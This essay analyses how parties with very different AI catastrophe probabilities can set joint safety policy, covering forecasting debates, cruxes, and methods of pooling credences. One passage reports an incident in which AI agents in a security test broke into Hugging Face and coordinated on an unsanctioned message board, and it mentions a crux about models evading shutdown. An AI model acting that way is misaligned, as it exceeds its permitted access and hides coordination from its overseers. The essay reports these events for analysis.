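# Making joint AI safety policy when the parties assign very different probabilities to catastrophe

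## The disagreement over AI catastrophe and what a joint policy has to settle

AI safety policy consists of the laws, treaties and company rules that aim to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with familiar problems such as fraud, faulty products and cyberattacks. A smaller and far more contested part deals with the possibility of a catastrophe in which AI systems, or people using them, kill a large share of humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. The legislators, companies and governments that have to agree on rules to prevent this put its probability anywhere from about one in a thousand to more than one in two. They cannot wait until they agree on the probability, because companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime and having no rule is also a policy. They therefore need a common policy that each party can defend given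 its own estimate of the danger.

A party's *credence* in an event is the probability it assigns to that event, given what it knows. People in AI circles often call a credence in catastrophe p(doom).

### Stated credences in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed a colleague's public warning. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) He wrote of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a post that Shendruk (2026) quotes and criticises in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Common Dreams reported that he also called the risk from present models low, so his figure concerns systems that companies have yet to build.

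A month later, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" as a result of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, with no date. He claimed no precision for the number, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), and expected the underlying disputes to stay open until it was too late to change course. On 23 October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three within ten years, EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

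People at the other end tend to decline to give a number. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards any estimate as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the probability is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. This makes the spread of views hard to measure, because the most widely quoted figures come from people worried enough to publish one.

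Surveys help a little with this. The best-known series, by the research group AI Impacts, asks AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reprints the 2023 wording, which sets no time limit. Half of the respondents answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The same article quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who refused to fill in the survey because he thought its questions presupposed an existential threat. If many other sceptics also refused, the median is too high.

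A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports. That answer doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is either, since one respondent may want a slowdown at 3% and another only at 60%.

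### Different events, different time spans

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives a probability of "maybe 20%" that AI misalignment stops you from going about life normally within a single year. He counted collateral damage such as a major war, so his estimate is not directly comparable with Hubinger's, though it looks far more alarming.

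Experts' estimates of AI risk can change greatly with the wording of the question alone. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these medians is 125 times the lowest, though both come from the same experts. The median was 62% for a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

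The missing dates matter as much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a standard formula to convert between a yearly hazard and a probability over a longer period. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard adds up to H over some period, the probability over that period is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A 10% probability over ten years corresponds to H = 0.105, or roughly 1.05% a year. If that yearly hazard stays constant until 2100, the probability reaches about 54%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Irving's 50% could therefore reflect the same view, applied to different periods. Probably neither of them thinks the hazard is constant, so this does not reconstruct their beliefs, but it shows how little one can infer from comparing the two figures without dates.

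Estimates can also differ because one is conditional and another is not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% in a full-speed takeoff, where AI development accelerates sharply and nobody holds it back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline and notes that it should be higher than an unconditional estimate. Someone who agrees with the 75%, but gives a full-speed takeoff a one-in-three chance and sees almost no danger otherwise, would put the unconditional probability at about 25%.

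Negotiators can clear up this part of the disagreement by writing down the event, the date and the conditions, but a large gap remains. After months of trying to persuade one another, participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely on the same question, the probability of extinction through AI by 2100. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%. Among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, the 25th-percentile estimate was at most a hundredth of that.

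### The running example and its threshold

How much such a gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution, such as a licensing scheme or a delay before training larger models, would halve the risk but cause a loss of 10 units. A party that assigns catastrophe a probability of p expects to lose 1,000p without the precaution and 500p + 10 with it. The precaution is therefore worthwhile only if 500p exceeds 10, which means p must be above 2%.

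Two parties have to set AI safety policy together. The *concerned party* assigns a probability of 20% to AI catastrophe, and the *sceptical party* assigns 0.12%. These figures come from two groups of forecasters who debated AI extinction for eight weeks. The two parties agree on how good or bad each outcome would be and differ only in the probability they assign to catastrophe.

| | Concerned party | Sceptical party |
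|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |
| Odds of catastrophe | 1 to 4 | about 1 to 832 |
| Expected loss without the precaution | 200 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 110 | 10.6 |
| Net gain from the precaution | +90 | −9.4 |

Both parties are being reasonable, because each is right about what the precaution is worth given its own credence. They only need to agree on whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 2%, since a person at 3% and a person at 90% would both take the precaution. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security specialists to compare the probability of AI catastrophe with a threshold of their own, which is roughly the same kind of question. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% placed the probability at or above the threshold they would set for pushing for continued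 US leadership in AI.

The table also gives *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Odds make it easy to see how much evidence would change a party's mind. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying a party's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds. A credence of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. To move up to 2%, the sceptical party would need evidence about 17 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. To move down to 2%, the concerned party would need evidence a little over 12 times as probable in a world that isn't heading for catastrophe as in one that is. That is a lot of evidence, but a few independent pieces of moderately strong evidence would be enough, provided both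 parties agree on how to read them.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy at all

Some critics object to using these probabilities at all. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, and Geoffrey Hinton, who puts it at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

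Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Car insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no such reference class of comparable past events. Physicists can estimate the frequency of giant asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement. A good record might justify trusting a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record could not, in practice, reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. In it, one forecaster always reports the true probability, while another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Telling from results which of them is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under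 the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants to use track records to choose between 0.01% and 1%, but it has less force against high figures. The number of forecasts required falls steeply as the lowest probability a forecaster gives rises, and a forecaster who never went below 20% would stand out after a few thousand forecasts. The case against a 20% credence in AI catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on the lack of a reference class.

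They add the political premise that a liberal democracy may not restrict its citizens on the basis of beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these forecasts, and should instead choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. In the running example, a government that turns down the precaution acts as it would if it put the risk below 2%. It may never have written down a probability, but given the costs in the example, its choice makes sense only if the risk is small.

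Narayanan and Kapoor have two responses to this. They distrust expected-value reasoning when the stakes are enormous, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however improbable God's existence. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. Both positions are respectable, but they concern how to decide under uncertainty, and a concerned party can reject them as reasonably as a sceptical party can reject a 20% forecast. I think the concerned party should concede that, as the objection shows, no party can oblige another to accept its probability estimate.

 

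The example shows a limit of their recommendation. Both parties can support a measure that costs nothing and removes a hundredth of the risk, but it reduces the concerned party's expected loss only from 200 units to 198. The reader who commented on the essay asked for policies that also help if the risk is high, which are much harder to find.

### Facts, values and the terms of an agreement

Parties can also disagree about a precaution for reasons unrelated to p. The 2% threshold is the precaution's cost, 10, divided by the loss it could be expected to prevent if catastrophe were otherwise certain, 500. Someone who thinks the precaution removes only a twenty-fifth of the risk would put that prevented loss at 40, which raises the threshold to 25%, and would reject the precaution even if they put p at 20%. This disagreement is still about facts, and evidence about how well such precautions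 work could in principle settle it.

No forecast could resolve a disagreement about values, so the running example holds them fixed. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he does not know how worried to be, reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. He is in effect counting the people alive now. Others also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss far larger. If the sceptical party instead valued a catastrophe at 100,000 units, its threshold would drop to 0.02% and it would want the precaution at its present credence of 0.12%. A concerned party that valued the loss at only 90 units would reject the precaution.

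The *Pareto condition* is the rule that if every party prefers one option to another, the group should too. It doesn't settle whether to adopt the 10-unit precaution, because one party wants it and the other doesn't. If the same precaution required only half a unit, the sceptical party would expect a net gain of 0.1 units, so both parties would want it and the group should adopt it. The *fallback* is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. When the fallback is no precaution, the sceptical party gets the outcome it prefers by refusing to sign, so the concerned party has to offer it something in return for signing.

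The parties can proceed in three broad ways. They can pool their credences into a single probability, by some form of averaging, and use it to decide whether the precaution is worth taking. They can bargain, keeping their own credences and looking for terms that both prefer to the fallback, perhaps a less demanding precaution or a concession on another issue. Or they can hedge by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whichever credence is nearer the truth. For example, they could adopt a rule now that takes effect only if specified evidence appears, which the sceptical party may accept because it doubts that the evidence ever will.

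## Forecasters who argued about AI extinction for eight weeks

Pooling, bargaining and hedging all take the disagreement as given. The parties could first try to resolve it by debate. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two long debates between people with opposing views on AI catastrophe, and neither brought those views much closer.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the organisers offered prizes for good written arguments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, the median AI specialist ended the tournament with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a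 tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Both would exceed the 2% threshold in the running example if it used this broader definition of catastrophe, though the superforecasters' median would do so only slightly.

The two groups also agreed that AI should get the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. People whose probabilities differ eightfold can evidently still agree about what to do, and two opposed groups of AI analysts have since written a joint statement.

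Some readers thought the forecasters failed to converge because they hadn't engaged deeply with the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction before, and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. The Institute designed its second debate partly to test that explanation.

### The 2023 debate

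*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran through April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% and argued the case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them, and others came from the wider effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The concerned group therefore represents one school of thought better than it represents AI researchers in general. Because the organisers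 picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the opposing view. The sceptics also read a set of texts on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In a survey at the end, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the outcome.

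The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Credence in AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
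| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Expressed as odds, the two groups' median forecasts differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Little of this modest convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

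The final ranges do not overlap, and the running example's threshold of 2% falls almost exactly between them. If the 22 participants had voted on the precaution, eight weeks of argument would have changed one vote, that of a sceptic who moved from 3%, where they would have supported it, to 2%, where it breaks even.

Scientists who try this format on ordinary research questions do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These scientists could usually run an experiment together, which nobody can do for extinction.

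### Cruxes and what they are worth

The nearest substitute is a *crux*, a question that will be settled fairly soon and whose answer would change someone's credence in the catastrophe. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if the answer were yes.

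A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important, since a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen teaches little on average. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call the value of information. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" on the crux. The value is

P(C) · D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from replacing the old credence p with the new credence q. Take a forecaster at 20% who gives the crux a 35% chance and would move to 28% on a "yes" and 15.7% on a "no". With logarithms to base 10, the crux is worth 0.0045. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux supplies about 2% of what there is to learn. The concerned group's better questions were worth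 about that much.

To find out which answers would bring the groups together, the researchers compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. In the median pair, the concerned participant started at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap, moving them to 30.5% and 0.22%, while a "no" would move them to 19.4% and just under 0.2%. The researchers merged the pair's own forecasts of a "yes", 31.5% and 15%, into a single 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The crux would therefore remove about one point, or 5.35%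 of the disagreement on the researchers' logarithmic measure. Most of that reduction comes from the concerned participant lowering their forecast after a "no".

Part of the reason is that a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. The sceptical party, at 0.12%, can therefore give at most a 6% chance to evidence that would raise its probability to 2% or more, because 6% of 2% is 0.12%. So it must expect to stay unpersuaded. This expectation makes cruxes poor tools for reaching agreement in advance, but it may also make a sceptic willing to sign a trigger rule based on one.

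These forecasts may be unreliable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. Concerned participants' median credence in existential catastrophe given a "yes" was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. They also said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, although political attention to AI led three of them to change theirs during the same weeks. And the researchers found by resampling their data that, with eleven people in a group, much of the ranking of the cruxes could be due to chance.

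### Cruxes that events have already tested

Most of the questions run until 2030, but at least one was settled in 2026. That question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of those lists, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a "yes" a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The question was nearly useless as a crux, because the answer should have barely changed either group's forecast of catastrophe. The sceptics' median credence in catastrophe was 0.12% given a "yes" and 0.10% given a "no", and the concerned group's was 20% given a "yes" and just under 24% given a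 "no".

A second crux is whether an AI system will forecast better than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The answer is close to "yes". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a few top human forecasters who no longer feel confident of beating AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing from this crux either.

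The METR crux matters more, and the evidence on it is suggestive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). This is some way short of a finding that models can copy themselves and resist being switched off in the wild. The incident fits better with another crux, which counts autonomous hacking as "power-seeking behavior" but resolves "yes" only if the developer also tries to disable or destroy the system in response. Even after a "yes", the median sceptic expected to raise their probability of extinction only to 0.2%.

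### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work.

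The two groups disagreed about when these outcomes might happen. The concerned group put the chance of one occurring before 2100 at 35%, and the sceptics put it at 7.6%. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the figures were 1% and 20%. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The 30% is of limited help in making a joint policy, because a sceptic who expects centuries of warning can accept it and still see no reason to take precautions now.

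The sceptics still took the risk seriously. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 1%, against 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a catastrophe call for the same response, since both "easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". That person's threshold is evidently below the running example's 2%.

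### Why the arguments persuaded so few

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, since a long chain of things would have to go wrong first. The concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would go on thriving beside something more intelligent, given that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, adds in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that sceptics saw the world as more resilient, and that people disagreed about humanity's ability to coordinate.

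One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this is a difference in worldview. If the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it favours. Another reader thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because precedent counts against the prediction. The study covered only AI, so we can't tell from it which interpretation is right.

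Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out such a stalemate. If two people start with the same prior credences, update them rationally on whatever they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current credences, then their current credences must be equal, even if each has seen evidence that the other has not. Common knowledge means that both people know these things, both know that both know them, and so on.

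The participants came fairly close to meeting one condition, because they discussed their forecasts and reasons openly for weeks. But they did not have identical priors, the assumption that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also singles out as doubtful in practice, and they did not trust each other's rationality. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates of AI risk. Among cruxes due to resolve by 2030, the concerned group's most informative one was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all if those researchers had done so.

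This could be group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a kinder explanation, that people take it as a sign of new evidence when someone whose judgement they trust changes their mind. Either way, an expert panel drawn from one side is unlikely to persuade the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

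### Whether either side has earned more trust

If one group had proved better at forecasting, the parties could defer to it. The tournament's organisers could not wait for the outcomes of questions about 2050 and 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters did better at this, and high scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who have discussed forecasts together for years.

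Real outcomes are better evidence, and by mid-2025 they had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the scores. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. On this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These likelihood ratios favour the experts, but they can't simply be multiplied together, because the same surprise, the speed of progress in language models, lay behind all four results.

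Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy barely correlated with a person's estimate of long-run risk. The experts deserve some extra trust about how fast AI improves, which should worry sceptics who were counting on slow progress. But we can infer little from it about whether capable AI would kill anyone, and neither group has a track record of predicting that.

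The scores give the parties a reason to combine their forecasts instead of choosing between them. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, far more than any difference in accuracy between the groups.

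## Turning two probabilities into one: linear and geometric pooling

There are two standard ways to combine two probabilities, and in the running example they lead to opposite policies. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Write p₁ for the concerned party's credence, p₂ for the sceptical party's, and w for the concerned party's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The pooled probability is

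w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂.

With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give 10.06%.

*Geometric pooling* averages the odds, and does so by multiplying them. If the parties' odds are o₁ and o₂, the pooled odds are

o₁<sup>w</sup> · o₂<sup>1−w</sup>,

which with equal weights is the square root of their product. The odds in the example are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. Their product is about 1 to 3,329 and the square root of that is about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.70%.

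Linear pooling gives a probability of 10.06%, well above the 2% threshold, so the group expects a net gain of 40.3 units from the precaution and adopts it. Geometric pooling gives 1.70%, so the group expects a net loss of about 1.5 units and rejects it. The parties' views and the costs are the same in both cases, so the choice of formula determines the policy.

The results differ so much because a linear pool hardly changes when a small probability becomes even smaller. If the sceptical party lowered its estimate from 0.12% to 0.012%, the linear pool would fall only from 10.06% to 10.01%, while the geometric pool would fall from 1.70% to 0.54%. Linear pooling is also equivalent to averaging the parties' expected gains from the precaution. The average of +90 and −9.4 units is the same 40.3.

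A gap of almost exactly this size appears in a real estimate of AI risk. Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* gives a headline figure of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, using the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary average of the same results is 9.7%, and some readers thought this should have been the headline figure.

Supporters of linear pooling have a good argument. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw a ball from an urn in which 20% of the balls are red or from one in which 0.12% are. Your probability of drawing red is 10.06%, which is exactly the linear pool. Mennen argues more generally in *Average probabilities, not log odds* that if one of several models is right and you have no idea which, you should average their probabilities. This fits a single analyst torn between models better than it fits two negotiating parties, because neither party gives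 the other's view an even chance of being right.

### Splitting an event into parts

The best-known theorem in favour of linear pooling is that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling meets two conditions. The first is that the group's probability for an event depends only on the parties' probabilities for that event. The second is that if the parties agree about everything, the group adopts their shared opinion. Aczél and Wagner proved the theorem in 1980 and McConway in 1981, and Dietrich and List (2014) set out the conditions in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*.

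This follows from the fact that probabilities have to add up. If AI catastrophe is divided into loss of control and deliberate misuse, each party's probability for catastrophe is the sum of its probabilities for the two kinds, and the same must hold for the group. So the group has to get the same answer whether it pools the probabilities for each kind and adds the results or pools the totals directly. Only a weighted sum with fixed weights guarantees this, and the condition about shared opinions makes the weights sum to one. The running example has a single yes-or-no event with no parts to add, so the theorem doesn't rule out geometric pooling there as it stands.

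Policy questions rarely involve only two outcomes, and under geometric pooling the answer depends on how finely the parties divide the possibilities. Suppose the concerned party splits its 80% for "no catastrophe" into 60% for AI harmlessly displacing humans as the main force in the world and 20% for humans remaining in charge. The sceptical party splits its 99.88% into 10% and 89.88% between the same two futures. Geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of the parties' probabilities for each of the three outcomes, then rescales the results to sum to one. The pooled probability of catastrophe is now 2.26% instead of 1.70%, and the group adopts the precaution.

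Neither party has changed its probability of catastrophe, but they disagree about how to divide up the harmless futures. That disagreement lowers the pooled probability of those futures and raises that of catastrophe. Splitting catastrophe into types whose relative likelihood the parties disagree about lowers its pooled probability. If the concerned party gives 15% to loss of control and 5% to misuse, and the sceptical party gives 0.02% and 0.10%, geometric pooling puts the total probability of catastrophe at 1.38%. The official who drafts the list of outcomes could therefore determine the policy. Linear pooling gives 10.06% however the outcomes are divided.

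Geometric pooling can override a unanimous preference. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes two people, Rodrigo and Stefan, who both put the probability of a dry day at 50%. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of one in six and light rain one in three, while Stefan does the reverse. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes puts the probability of a dry day at about 51.5%. Suppose they must choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $99 if it stays dry. Each of them prefers the $100 bet, but a group that uses the pooled probability chooses the $99 one. This violates the Pareto condition, which requires the group to follow a unanimous preference. The economist Philippe Mongin showed that linear pooling is the only way of producing a single probability that never violates this condition, provided the parties value outcomes alike.

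### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

Geometric pooling has its own advantage when new evidence comes in. Suppose both parties learn something that they agree is 18 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They can each update and then pool their new probabilities, or pool first and then update the result.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
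| Linear pooling | 42.0% | 66.8% |
| Geometric pooling | 23.8% | 23.8% |

If the parties update first, the concerned party goes from 20% to 81.8% and the sceptical party from 0.12% to 2.1%, and the plain average of their updated probabilities is 42.0%. If they pool first, they start from 10.06%, or odds of about 1 to 9. The evidence then raises the odds to about 2 to 1, or 66.8%.

Statisticians call a pooling rule *externally Bayesian* if pooling before or after updating on the evidence gives the same result, because the group then responds to evidence as one person who follows Bayes' rule would. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules with this property and gave conditions under which the rule has to be geometric. Geometric pooling has the property because the evidence multiplies each party's odds by 18,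 which multiplies their product by 18 × 18. The pooled odds are the square root of that product, so they rise by a factor of 18, as they would if the group updated them directly.

A rule without this property lets people gain by choosing when to release evidence. Suppose a company has a reassuring test result that is six times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If the company publishes the result before the parties pool linearly, their pooled probability of catastrophe is 2.01% and they take the precaution. If it publishes afterwards, they update their pooled probability to 1.83% and reject the precaution.

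Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. They describe two equally expert racegoers, one who thinks a certain horse very likely won yesterday and one who thinks that very unlikely. Both then read that it won. The first racegoer now has the better record, so their opinion about today's race should count for more.

Howard Raiffa showed that under linear pooling, the order of pooling and updating stops mattering if each party's weight changes in proportion to the probability it had given to the evidence. In the running example, the concerned party thought the evidence about 4.3 times as probable as the sceptical party did, so its weight would rise from 50% to 81%. The weighted average of the updated credences is then 66.8%, the same as from pooling first. This seems fair, since a party gains influence when events go as it expected. But the parties would have to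 agree to it in advance, and the sceptical party may not want to risk losing most of its influence because of one piece of evidence.

The same mechanism can also make the linear pool link two events that both parties consider unrelated. Suppose the concerned party gives an engineered pandemic a 10% chance, the sceptical party gives it 1%, and both think it has nothing to do with AI catastrophe. The pooled probability of AI catastrophe is 10.06%, but it rises to 18.2% given a pandemic. A pandemic would make the concerned party look like the better forecaster, so its estimate for AI would get more weight. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a defect, because a bookmaker can make a sure profit from a group that still treats the two events as unrelated. Dietrich and List are less troubled when the parties' belief that two events are unrelated is accidental. Here that belief rests on what the parties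 think they know about the causes, so the objection has some force.

### Evidence that only one party has

So far we have assumed that both parties have seen the same evidence. If each has evidence of its own, averaging can give a misleading result even when they agree on the probability. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all put the probability of some event at 90%. Each started with a much lower estimate and raised it because of separate private information. Together they know more than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%, but every form of averaging leaves it at 90%.

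*Multiplicative pooling* deals with this case. It multiplies the parties' odds without taking a root, and for two parties it then divides by the odds o₀ that both held before they saw their private evidence:

o₁ · o₂ / o₀.

This counts each party's evidence once, at full strength. The result depends heavily on the starting point. In Mennen's example, two experts both say 25%. If they started at 50%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, and the group should be at 10%. If they started at 10%, each has found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the group should be at 50%.

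In the running example, a shared starting point of 1% gives a pooled probability of 2.9%, so the group adopts the precaution, whereas a shared starting point of 2% gives 1.45%, so the group rejects it. The parties would have to agree on what that starting point was, but people who disagree about AI may never have had one.

No formula correctly handles both private and shared evidence. Dietrich proves this in *A theory of Bayesian groups* for evidence outside the set of events to which the group assigns probabilities, such as a weather forecast when the group has credences only about the weather. If only the concerned party sees the evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, that party's odds rise 18-fold, but the geometric pool's odds rise only by a factor of √18, about 4.2. Multiplicative pooling correctly raises the group's odds 18-fold. If both parties see the same evidence, however, multiplicative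 pooling counts it twice and raises the group's odds 324-fold (18 × 18).

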